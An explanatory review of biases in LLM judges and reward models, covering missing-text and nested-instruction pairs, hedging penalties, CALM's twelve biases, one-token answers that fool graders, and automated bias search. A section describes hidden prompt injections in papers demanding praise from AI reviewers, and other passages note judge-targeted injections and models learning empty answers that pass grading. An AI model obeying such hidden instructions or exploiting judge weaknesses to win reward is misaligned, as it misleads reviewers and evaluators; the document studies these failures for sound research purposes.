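| Llama 3 70B | 17 | 65.4% | 39–85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 61.5% | 36–82% |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 50.0% | 26–74% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on preference data | 9 | 34.6% | 15–61% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3.8% | 0–28% |

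GPT-4o scored about 50% on this pattern, by far its lowest score. The next lowest is 91.2%, for length. A judge can score 50% by guessing, or by getting half the pairs right in both orders and the other half wrong in both. On LLMBar, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders 89.5% of the time, so it probably preferred the invented text consistently on about half of these pairs.

Mixtral's score is more informative. With only one right verdict out of 26, it clearly favours the invented text, even on so few pairs.

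When Park and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on what they call human preference data, its score on this pattern fell from 61.5% to 34.6%. Its scores rose on four of the other five patterns, so the training didn't make it a worse judge in general. Perhaps the preferred answer in such data nearly always does what the user asked, and the model learned to favor any answer that appears to do the task.

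Two papers offer a related argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers from human annotators. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that refuse, admit uncertainty or give little information. A response that asks for the missing article does all three. However, neither paper measures how raters judge answers when a text is missing. Human raters also can't be the whole explanation, because UltraFeedback, which supplied about 164,000 of the 268,000 training items, takes its ratings from GPT-4.

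Preference training doesn't always have this effect. Eurus and Starling were also trained on preference data, and they have the highest scores in the table. When Park and colleagues added their own counter-examples to the training data, the Llama judge reached 92.3%.

The fall of seven verdicts out of 26 could also be chance. A standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.05 if all the verdicts are treated as independent, and 0.17 if each pair counts once. Comparing the two judges pair by pair would be more precise, but the paper gives only the totals.

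### When the better answer is less obvious

Suppose the instruction is "Write a reply to the letter below", and there is no letter. One possible answer is a request for the letter. Another is a template: "Thank you for your letter of [date]. I'm sorry to say that I can't [request]." The template might be useful, and it invents nothing because the unknown parts stay blank, so a judge that scores it above a bare request isn't showing empty-reference bias. The judge would be showing that bias if it gave the higher score to a reply that made up the letter's contents, such as one accepting an invitation to a wedding in June. The best answer probably includes both the template and a request for the letter.

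A model can also guess and say that it is guessing. This hardly helps with the missing article, because the user could have meant any of millions, but it can help when there are fewer possibilities. For example, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the name Geronimo from a quiz question, which left "Of which tribe was this chief?" An answer that begins "If you mean Geronimo" makes the assumption clear and may well be right. Attempting the task is therefore acceptable as long as the answer doesn't present a guess as the user's own text or question.

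The hardest case is when the text exists but the judge can't see it. The user may have pasted the article into an earlier message, while the judge receives only the latest one. The summary may then be accurate, and asking for the article would be a failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this latent context and note that the prompt and response alone aren't enough to judge such errors. If most of the incomplete prompts in a chat log come from truncated conversations, the judge will more often be right to choose the summary. The remedy is to show the judge the whole conversation, as Park and colleagues do in their prompts for multi-turn data.

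This might also explain some of GPT-4o's errors. A prompt like LLMBar's doesn't specify that the instruction is complete as shown, so the judge could reasonably assume that the article was somewhere else. An easy way to test this would be to add a sentence saying that the user sent nothing more.

### How graders treat doubt and questions

There is little other direct evidence on how judges treat missing texts, but more on how they treat answers that express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark in which GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. In one part, the judge marks a single answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. In the other, it picks the correct answer from a pair. The table covers answers that were actually correct, and its first two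 columns use answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Accepted, plain | Accepted, hedged | Picked from the pair, both plain | Picked from the pair, correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

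GPT-4o rejected many correct answers because they contained a hedging phrase, even though it had a reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo is an exception in the first test but not in the second. Hedging hardly affected human graders, who marked 100 answers using a reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

The effect can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers.

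These judges all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may react less to hedging. A hedged answer still contains an answer the judge can credit, while a request for the missing article does not. Judges could therefore penalize asking more than hedging, but EMBER doesn't test this.

Human graders can also penalize a reply for asking a question. Two researchers graded the answers in their own study, *Wrong with Confidence*, using a rubric that said to record a reply that only asks for clarification as an abstention, but they often recorded it as incorrect. Both graded the same 19 such replies, and both marked all 19 as incorrect. A later audit changed the labels of 247 replies that only asked for clarification or refused. The graders had agreed with each other very well, but they had both applied a rule that wasn't in the rubric.

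Many benchmarks give no credit for asking. Kalai and colleagues consider a grader that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

The tenth was WildBench, where an LLM judge can rate an answer from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3–4 points to an answer that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way and 5–6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" might therefore score lower than an answer with made-up facts. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric and didn't measure how the judge scores such answers.

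The argument applies a little differently to the missing article. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but an invented summary has practically no chance of matching the article the user meant, so it can be rewarded only when the judge makes a mistake. A judge like Mixtral would make enough of these mistakes that inventing a summary would be the best strategy.

One solution is to give partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. The 2026 *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests what happens when the prompt states this rule. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains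 if the two answers disagree.

When the prompt didn't state the rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. But its score with a one-point penalty for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank GPT-5 higher without the safeguard, despite three times as many errors. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested. For missing texts, a judge would also have to check that the text is missing, or models could earn credit by asking needless questions.

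### How often models ask

These results concern judges, but how often a judge is given an invented summary depends on the models that write the answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, which is close to asking for a summary without including the article. They counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer, for example by giving caveats or answering only part of the question.

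Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it. They often made up the missing context and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning included doubts. Over the stages of its training, Tülu 3, an open model, got better at abstaining on some kinds of question but improved little where context was missing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

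In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions with several possible readings, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. The models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Yet when asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. A judge may similarly be able to spot a missing article when asked about it but ignore the gap when choosing a winner.

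Sadi and colleagues found that models asked for clarification much more often. They gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions that left out the name or thing being asked about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. When they did answer, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

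The two 2026 studies use different models and questions, so they don't show that models have become more willing to ask. For example, "Who played Annie?" seems complete, while "Of which tribe was this chief?" is obviously missing a name. Neither study tests a missing text, and Sadi and colleagues excluded questions that depend on a passage. A missing article is even more obvious than a missing name, so current models may well ask for it more than a third of the time.

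If so, judges will rarely see an invented summary in ordinary evaluations. But a rare answer can become common in training if it gets a high reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A judge that favours invented texts would probably make a model less likely to abstain, though the study didn't test this.

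## What happens when the input text contains its own instruction?

An input text can mislead a judge even when the text is complete. Suppose a user types "Translate into French: What is the capital of Spain?" The right answer is "Quelle est la capitale de l'Espagne ?" A model might instead reply "Madrid", which is true but isn't a translation.

Nested-instruction bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer that obeys an instruction inside the input text over one that obeys the user's actual instruction. For example, if the user asks for a French translation of "What is the capital of Spain?", a biased judge may prefer "Madrid" to the translation. Park and colleagues consider this pattern similar to content continuation, where the wrong answer carries on the input text, but harder to resist. A judge can reject a continuation such as "What is the capital of Portugal?" because it follows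 no instruction. "Madrid" correctly answers the question in the input, so to reject it the judge has to recognize that the question is only text to translate.

Some wrong answers are even more likely to fool a judge. "La capitale de l'Espagne est Madrid" is in French, accurate and on topic, so it would meet a rubric with those three criteria. It would fail only a criterion that checks whether the task was done, such as whether the output is still a question.

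### Scores on 12 nested-instruction pairs

Each judge gives 24 verdicts on the 12 nested-instruction pairs in EvalBiasBench. The intervals below count each pair once, and the last column repeats the content-continuation scores for comparison.

| Judge | Right verdicts (of 24) | Score | Approximate 95% interval | Content continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 91.7% | 65–99% | 100.0% |
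| Llama 3 70B | 16 | 66.7% | 39–86% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 41.7% | 19–68% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 33.3% | 14–61% | 87.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 12.5% | 3–40% | 62.5% |

Nested instructions seem to be harder than content continuation. In the paper's results, 17 of the 18 judges and reward models scored lower on them, and the other scored the same on both. Mixtral clearly favours the nested answer, since its whole interval lies below 50%. GPT-3.5 leans the same way, but its interval includes 50%.

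The judge's prompt may add to the difficulty. LLMBar's prompt puts the user's whole message under a single heading, "Instruction", so the question about Spain appears under the same label as the request to translate it.

### Why the retrained judge reached only 50%

Park and colleagues added 8,504 counter-examples to their Llama judge's training data, each a pair in which the worse answer looks appealing but contains a serious error. The retrained judge scored at least 83% on each of the other five patterns but only 50.0% on nested instructions. A reward model retrained on the same pairs rose from 58.3% to 83.3% on that pattern.

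The content of the pairs is probably part of the explanation. The researchers found it hard to make GPT-4 write wrong answers with a chosen bias, so they asked for particular kinds of error instead. None of these involves an instruction inside an input text. In the closest kind, GPT-4 answers a similar but different instruction. For example, the user wants ten ways to save energy, and the wrong answer lists ten ways to save water. A judge can reject that list because the prompt doesn't mention saving water, but it can't reject "Madrid" for the same reason, because the question about Spain is in the prompt.

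That doesn't explain why the reward model did better with the same pairs, but most of the final gap existed before either model saw them. Ordinary preference data had lowered the judge's score from 41.7% to 29.2%, or seven correct verdicts. The new pairs helped both models almost equally, raising the judge to 12 and the reward model from 14 to 20.

The new pairs also made up a larger share of the reward model's training items, about 11% compared with 3% for the judge. Park and colleagues suggest that reward models also tend to do better on EvalBiasBench because their training directly widens the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, while a judge is only trained to write the right verdict. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

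The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the judge's interval (25–75%) overlaps with the reward model's (55–95%). The same retraining cut the reward model's correct verdicts on familiar knowledge from 22 to 14, a larger change than its gain on nested instructions.

### Models make the same mistake when they answer

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can carry out a task on a text that contains another task. Their benchmark, DIM-Bench, has 2,000 requests to translate, proofread, rewrite or restyle such texts. They ran it on six models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often GPT-4o translated the text as asked, with 100 texts of each kind.

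| Text to translate | Translated as asked |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 96% |
| Request for computer code | 77% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 72% |
| Multiple-choice question about a social stereotype | 26% |
| Passage followed by a question about it | 7% |

The researchers checked the failures on the passages by hand and found that most were attempts to answer the question. GPT-4o did worse on longer passages, translating 31% correctly when they averaged 362 tokens and 2% when they averaged 3,007. It would probably do much better on a question about Spain without a passage.

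The problem occurred even though the prompts clearly labelled the instruction and the input. Adding a warning to treat any embedded question as text raised Llama 3.1 70B's success rate on the passages to only 13%. Putting the instruction after the text usually lowered success rates further. On requests for code, Llama's fell from 82% to 8%.

GPT-4o was also the judge in this study, so it was grading a mistake that it often made itself. Hwang and colleagues made the grading easier by asking it two or three narrow questions about each output instead of asking for an overall verdict. For example, one question was whether a translated question still had its multiple-choice format, a check that "Madrid" would fail. A judge that is only asked to pick the better answer has to come up with that check itself.

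*ASIDE* (2025) measures more directly whether a model can tell instructions from data. Its test has 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and an input text. The researchers insert an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the instruction or the input text. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it appears in the instruction and ignores it when it appears in the input text.

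In a similar test, a judge could compare "Madrid" with the French question twice, once after the full request and once after "What is the capital of Spain?" alone. "Madrid" should lose the first comparison and win the second. A judge that always preferred direct answers would get only the second right. EvalBiasBench includes only the first kind of comparison, so a judge could do well on its nested-instruction pairs just by avoiding direct answers.

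### Three places for a misleading instruction

Only an instruction in the user's input text can produce nested-instruction bias, although instructions can also reach the judge through the answer or the judge's own prompt.

| Where the text is | Who would act on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's input | The answering model | The question about Spain inside the request to translate |
| The answer | The judge | A translation followed by a request for full marks |
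| The judge's own prompt | The judge | A note that most people prefer the second translation |

With a nested instruction, nobody is trying to influence the judge. The model that wrote "Madrid" may simply have misread the request.

A request for full marks inside an answer is a form of prompt injection, which means planting text in a model's input to change what the model does. A judge might not be fooled by "Madrid" but still follow such a request, or the reverse. The constant reply that topped AlpacaEval is also prompt injection, because its text was aimed at the judge.

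Whoever runs the judge controls its prompt, so a misleading cue there is usually a flaw in the test rather than something a model can exploit. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), the paper behind the CALM catalogue, tests the effect of such cues by changing the judge's instructions while keeping the question and both answers the same. Zhou and colleagues call this effect context bias. One of their examples is a statement that 90% of people believe the second answer is better.

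A prompt that favours one answer can correct a verdict. In an example from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a Qwen3 judge compared two computer programs, of which only the first was correct. With a neutral prompt, it flagged a possible error in the first program and chose the second. With a prompt that favoured the first, it chose the first. The judge might well have switched even if the first program had been wrong, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a prompt is fair.

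### Hidden text for AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some research papers contained instructions that human readers couldn't see but an AI reviewer would read. In this case, the paper is the answer being judged, and the reviewer's language model is the judge. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls this an obvious extension of the hidden instructions that job applicants had put in their résumés.

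*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers on arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, and three outlined in detail what to praise and which small faults to mention. The true number is probably higher, because authors could add the instructions for peer review and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

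One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the instruction as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would work just as well with an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a similar view. Its *Publication Ethics*, updated that July, classes hidden requests for a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though ICML reviewers weren't allowed to use language models. It compares them to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but didn't reject them because the conference was about a week away. The later rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* are stricter, and an author can lose every submission over one such paper, even if some co-authors didn't know about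 the hidden text.

According to Lin, as of July 2025 Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap that ICML set in 2026 for reviewers who used language models. The organisers hid a neutral instruction in every submitted paper, which told the model to include two phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They found 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models but did. After checking each case by hand, they rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

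In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. So recent models still often act on instructions in a text they are only supposed to review. But this instruction only asked for two extra phrases, which a model can add while still writing an honest review, whereas a demand for praise conflicts with that task. When Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, hidden demands for praise had no effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers are highly vulnerable to hidden instructions and others are much more resistant.

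Human reviewers can also be unsure who added an instruction to a paper. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) set a similar trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the hidden text in one paper and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He changed his mind after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online.

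### When the user wants the embedded request carried out

Ignoring every instruction in an input text would also be a mistake. Suppose a user pastes in an email from a colleague that reads "Could you send me the sales figures by Friday?" If the user's own message is "Translate into French", a draft reply to the colleague is wrong. If the message is "Can you deal with this?", a translation is useless and the user probably wants a draft reply. The judge has to decide from the user's own words which response is right.

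However, a user who asks "Can you deal with this?" about an email hasn't authorised every instruction it might contain. If a stranger's email requested the user's private files, the better answer would point out the request and check with the user before sending anything.

An answer can also translate the question and answer it, as in "Quelle est la capitale de l'Espagne ? (Madrid.)" Under the rules in LLMBar's judge prompt, an output shouldn't contain more than the instruction asks for, so this answer should lose to the plain translation. It should still beat "Madrid" alone, because it includes the translation the user wanted.

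The existing tests mostly exclude such cases. EvalBiasBench leaves out pairs without a clear winner, and Hwang and colleagues left out summaries because users might reasonably want different things from a summary. A judge could therefore do well on both tests and still handle the email badly.

The answer to even a clear request can look like prompt injection. If a user types "Translate into French: Give this answer full marks", the correct response is "Donnez la note maximale à cette réponse". A judge that obeyed the translated sentence would give full marks for the wrong reason, and one that rejected every answer containing such a sentence would penalise a correct translation.

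## What does the six-pattern catalogue leave out?

Each of Park and colleagues' six patterns pairs a right answer with a wrong one that has some feature that biases the judge toward it. The catalogue leaves out cases where something in the judge's own prompt affects its verdict, and cases where a judge that grades one answer at a time accepts an answer with almost nothing in it. Later catalogues cover some of these cases but omit several of the original six patterns.

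### CALM and its twelve biases

CALM, the catalogue in *Justice or Prejudice?*, lists twelve biases. It divides a judge's prompt into the instructions to the judge, the user's question and the answers. The researchers test for most of the biases by changing the instructions or an answer and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

| Bias | What the researchers change | Where the cue is |
|---|---|---|
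| Verbosity | They lengthen the worse answer | Answer |
| Authority | They add a fake book, quotation or web address | Answer |
| Sentiment | They make the better answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful | Answer |
| Fallacy oversight | They scramble the logic of the better answer | Answer |
| Position | They change the order of the answers | Layout of the prompt |
| Compassion fade | They show which models wrote the answers | Label in the prompt |
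| Bandwagon | They claim that, say, 90% of people prefer one answer | Judge's instructions |
| Distraction | They add that one assistant loves pasta | Judge's instructions |
| Diversity | They give an answer's author an identity, such as refugee | Judge's instructions |
| Chain of thought | They ask the judge to solve the question first | Judge's instructions |
| Refinement awareness | They show the earlier draft of an improved answer | Judge's prompt |
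| Self-enhancement | They have the judge grade its own answers | None |

Only the first four biases concern the wording of an answer, so a model can't exploit the others directly by writing differently.

For most of the biases, the judge gives a first verdict on each pair, then sees the pair again in two versions, one unchanged and one with the cue. This gives two measures:

robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same with the cue

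consistency rate = share of verdicts that stay the same on a plain repetition

The robustness rate means little without the consistency rate. GPT-4 Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a fake citation appeared, close to the 85.6% it kept on a plain repetition, so its robustness rate is little evidence that the citation swayed it. ChatGPT kept 66.2% with the citation and 90.6% on repetition, so the citations did affect its verdicts.

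The table shows five of the six judges, all from 2024 or earlier. The first three columns use CALM's mathematics and science questions, and the last three use preference data.

| Judge | Worse answer longer | Better answer emotional | Repetition | Fake citation | Claimed majority | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 80.4% | 99.8% | 66.2% | 68.8% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 65.3% | 99.0% | 84.6% | 63.8% | 85.6% |
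| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 69.9% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 92.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 66.0% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 61.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 88.4% | 65.1% | 99.4% | 77.9% | 71.0% | 90.4% |

Emotional tone has the largest effect on the mathematics and science questions, but it would be a bad way to game these judges because they penalised it. Their accuracy typically fell when the better answer was made emotional and rose when the worse one was. Fear had the most effect and cheerfulness the least. The robustness rate, like Lukassen and colleagues' excess, doesn't show whether a cue helps or hurts an answer.

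Two of the other measures are also easy to misread. The fallacy test scrambles the logic of the better answer, which makes it the worse one, so the paper counts a changed verdict as correct. GPT-4o's rate of 98.4% means it nearly always changed its verdict. For self-enhancement, the error is the relative difference between a judge's score for its own answers and other models' scores for them, ignoring the sign. ChatGPT's error is 8.9% because it rated its own answers lower than the other models did (5.21 against 5.72), while Qwen2's is 16.1% because it rated its own answers higher (7.64 against 6.58).

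### Four patterns missing from CALM

CALM's verbosity bias corresponds to the length pattern in Park and colleagues' catalogue. Its authority bias covers the citations in the concreteness pattern, but not the figures or technical terms. The other four patterns, empty reference, nested instruction, content continuation and familiar knowledge, are missing from CALM.

This follows from CALM's method, which changes the judge's instructions or the answers but never the user's question. Testing for empty-reference bias means removing the article from the user's message, and testing nested instructions means starting with a message that contains one. The invented summary and the answer "Madrid" are wrong because of how they relate to the user's message, and adding a cue to an existing answer can't produce that kind of error.

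Neither catalogue covers the order of the criteria in a rubric, which *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tests, or anchoring, where a judge stays close to a score it has already seen. CALM's refinement test comes closest to measuring anchoring. The judge scored an improved answer once alone and once with the earlier draft in view. GPT-4o's average score fell from 7.44 to 7.20 with the draft, while Claude 3.5's rose from 7.51 to 7.68. The test provides little evidence about anchoring because these shifts are small and go in opposite directions, and because the judge saw an earlier text rather than an earlier score.

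### Answers with almost nothing in them

A response consisting only of a colon would lose almost any pairwise comparison, so a catalogue based on answer pairs is unlikely to include it. Such a response can do much better when a judge grades one answer at a time. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the reference. They tried ten responses that contain no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages.

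The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepts as correct. The average below covers all ten responses on five test sets, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one test set.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
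| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The rates at which judges accept these answers vary a lot between test sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school problems, but to none in a set that covers many subjects. GPT-4o did worst with the promise to solve the problem step by step, which it accepted as the answer to 53.6% of grade-school arithmetic questions.

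Perhaps the judge solves the question, finds that the reference answer is right and accepts the response without checking it. One result supports this. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. But it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain reasoning questions, so there must be another cause.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader set of tricks on 471 mathematics problems. Its 13 families of wrong answers include empty symbols such as a lone "{", gibberish, HTML or markdown, prompt injection, and prefixes such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, accepted 29.7% of the empty symbols and 61.6% of the "answer explanation" family.

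In this test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols, but it accepted a single colon for 86.6% of MATH questions in Zhao and colleagues' test. The prompts may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues say they improved the prompt for specially trained judges by adding the question, so the general models may have judged without it. That would fit the large drop Zhao and colleagues saw when they removed the question.

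Both teams first noticed such answers when models learned to produce them in training. The tests used judges from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for the judges of late 2026.

### Patterns in legal answers

Some patterns matter mainly in one field. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,203 answer pairs into 13 patterns, eight of them for questions about law, policy and compliance. For the legal pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the pairs under an attorney's supervision.

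The researchers tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Unlike LLM judges, these models have no written instructions to follow, so the results may not apply to judges. The table shows how often the models scored the good answer higher.

| Pattern | What the worse answer does | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge stripping | Removes words such as "likely" | 60.0% | 21.4–77.1% |
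| Missing elements | Omits one part of a legal test | 62.0% | 45.7–78.6% |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 70.5% | 46.3–95.5% |
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 76.8% | 33.9–98.4% |
| Legalese padding | Gives the same ruling in heavier legal language | 78.1% | 60.9–87.0% |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user seems to want | 83.8% | 51.4–98.6% |
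| Safety disclaimers | Gives disclaimers instead of an answer | 86.6% | 64.3–98.6% |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 97.0% | 87.1–100% |

Neither Park and colleagues' catalogue nor CALM includes hedge stripping or user-aligned reasoning. The hedging result fits the earlier finding that judges mark down hedged answers. In law, removing "likely" can turn a sound answer into a false one. Made-up sources and citation inflation are legal versions of concreteness, which the catalogue already covers.

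Burden inversion is a legal error, but it's doubtful whether it belongs on the list, because six of the eight models never preferred the inverted answer. Legalese padding has the opposite problem, because the worse answer reaches the same ruling and may only be harder to read.

The other five patterns are the five subsets of LLMBar under new names. "Neighbor drift" and "instruction drift" both describe an answer to a different instruction, and differ only in where Zeng and colleagues got that instruction. "Confident errors" is GPTOut, and the paper describes these answers as containing factual errors. But the answer "Nickname" from that subset is useless rather than false.

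### Searching for biases automatically

People found the patterns described so far by reading judges' mistakes or by making up tests. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, use language models to do the search. They start with seven known biases, including length, authority and sentiment, and repeat these steps up to four times:

1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, takes pairs from the test set RewardBench and rewrites the wrong answers to show a known bias.
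2. The judge under test picks an answer and explains its choice. If it picked the wrong one, it has to explain its reasoning in more depth.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names a bias behind each error and merges names that seem to mean the same thing.
4. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in the 620 pairs of JudgeBench. If the judge makes more errors than it did on the original pairs, the bias counts as validated and joins the list.

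| Judge | Biases validated | Error rate, original pairs | Average error rate, rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The rise averaged 6.9 percentage points. It was largest in mathematics (11.1 points), where the judges had initially made the fewest errors. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones had fewer validated biases.

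The validation rule is very loose because it accepts any rise in errors. One of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases is "moral licensing", a term from psychology for feeling free to behave badly after doing something good. It raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. In later rounds, the judge's error rate on the original pairs was also 37.1%. The rewriting can also make a wrong answer right. In a sample the researchers checked, the share of pairs whose two answers agreed rose from 6.6% to 8.5%. A rise of less than a percentage point is therefore no evidence of a bias. The average rise is probably also too high, because it leaves out every candidate that failed the test.

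The search finds cues that the older catalogues miss, especially in code. Qwen2.5-7B's errors suggested that it preferred well-formatted code with small faults to plainer code that works. Mistral-7B seemed to prefer code with more annotations, even when it did the same thing as the alternative. A teacher model inferred these preferences from the judges' explanations, so they are better treated as guesses to test.

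Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten versions of each JudgeBench pair, kept those that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders, and checked them by hand, which left 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on JudgeBench to 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro, and from 38.9% to 60.8% on the coding pairs. Across five strong judges, the overall error rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points. Biases found in a very small model can therefore mislead larger ones, but the size of the increase is largely due to the filter, which kept only pairs that had already fooled a capable judge.

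### Does a longer list contain more weaknesses?

Many of the new names seem to overlap. Qwen3-8B's 14 biases include length, elaboration, explanation and information, which all amount to a preference for more material. The list also includes both "educational value" and "educational" bias, and both "action" and "actionable information" bias. Merging these would leave about nine, and one of those, length bias, isn't new because it was on the starting list.

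The list of biases for Qwen2.5-1.5B has separate entries for "action", "actionable" and "actionability" bias. It also includes one bias towards simple explanations and another towards complex ones. Both could be real if the judge prefers simplicity in some cases and complexity in others, but both could also have passed the test by chance, because this judge was wrong on almost half of the original pairs and so was close to guessing.

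Length may also account for many of the other patterns. Lai and colleagues tested this on RewardBench by cutting the rewritten answers back to about their original length. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate was 24.9% on the original pairs, 46.4% after rewriting and 27.9% after the cut. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Because some of the increase remained, they conclude that length isn't the main cause, but more than four fifths of the increase disappeared for both judges. Length probably accounts for a smaller share than that, since the cut also removed the ends of the answers, which makes them worse and may remove the cue itself.

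Liu and colleagues looked for a common cause inside their reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, or a point in space. For each pattern, the researchers took the pairs that had fooled the model and found the average direction from the good answer to the bad one. They also found a "style" direction, from the shortest good answers to the longest ones. The similarity between the pattern directions and the style direction averaged 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

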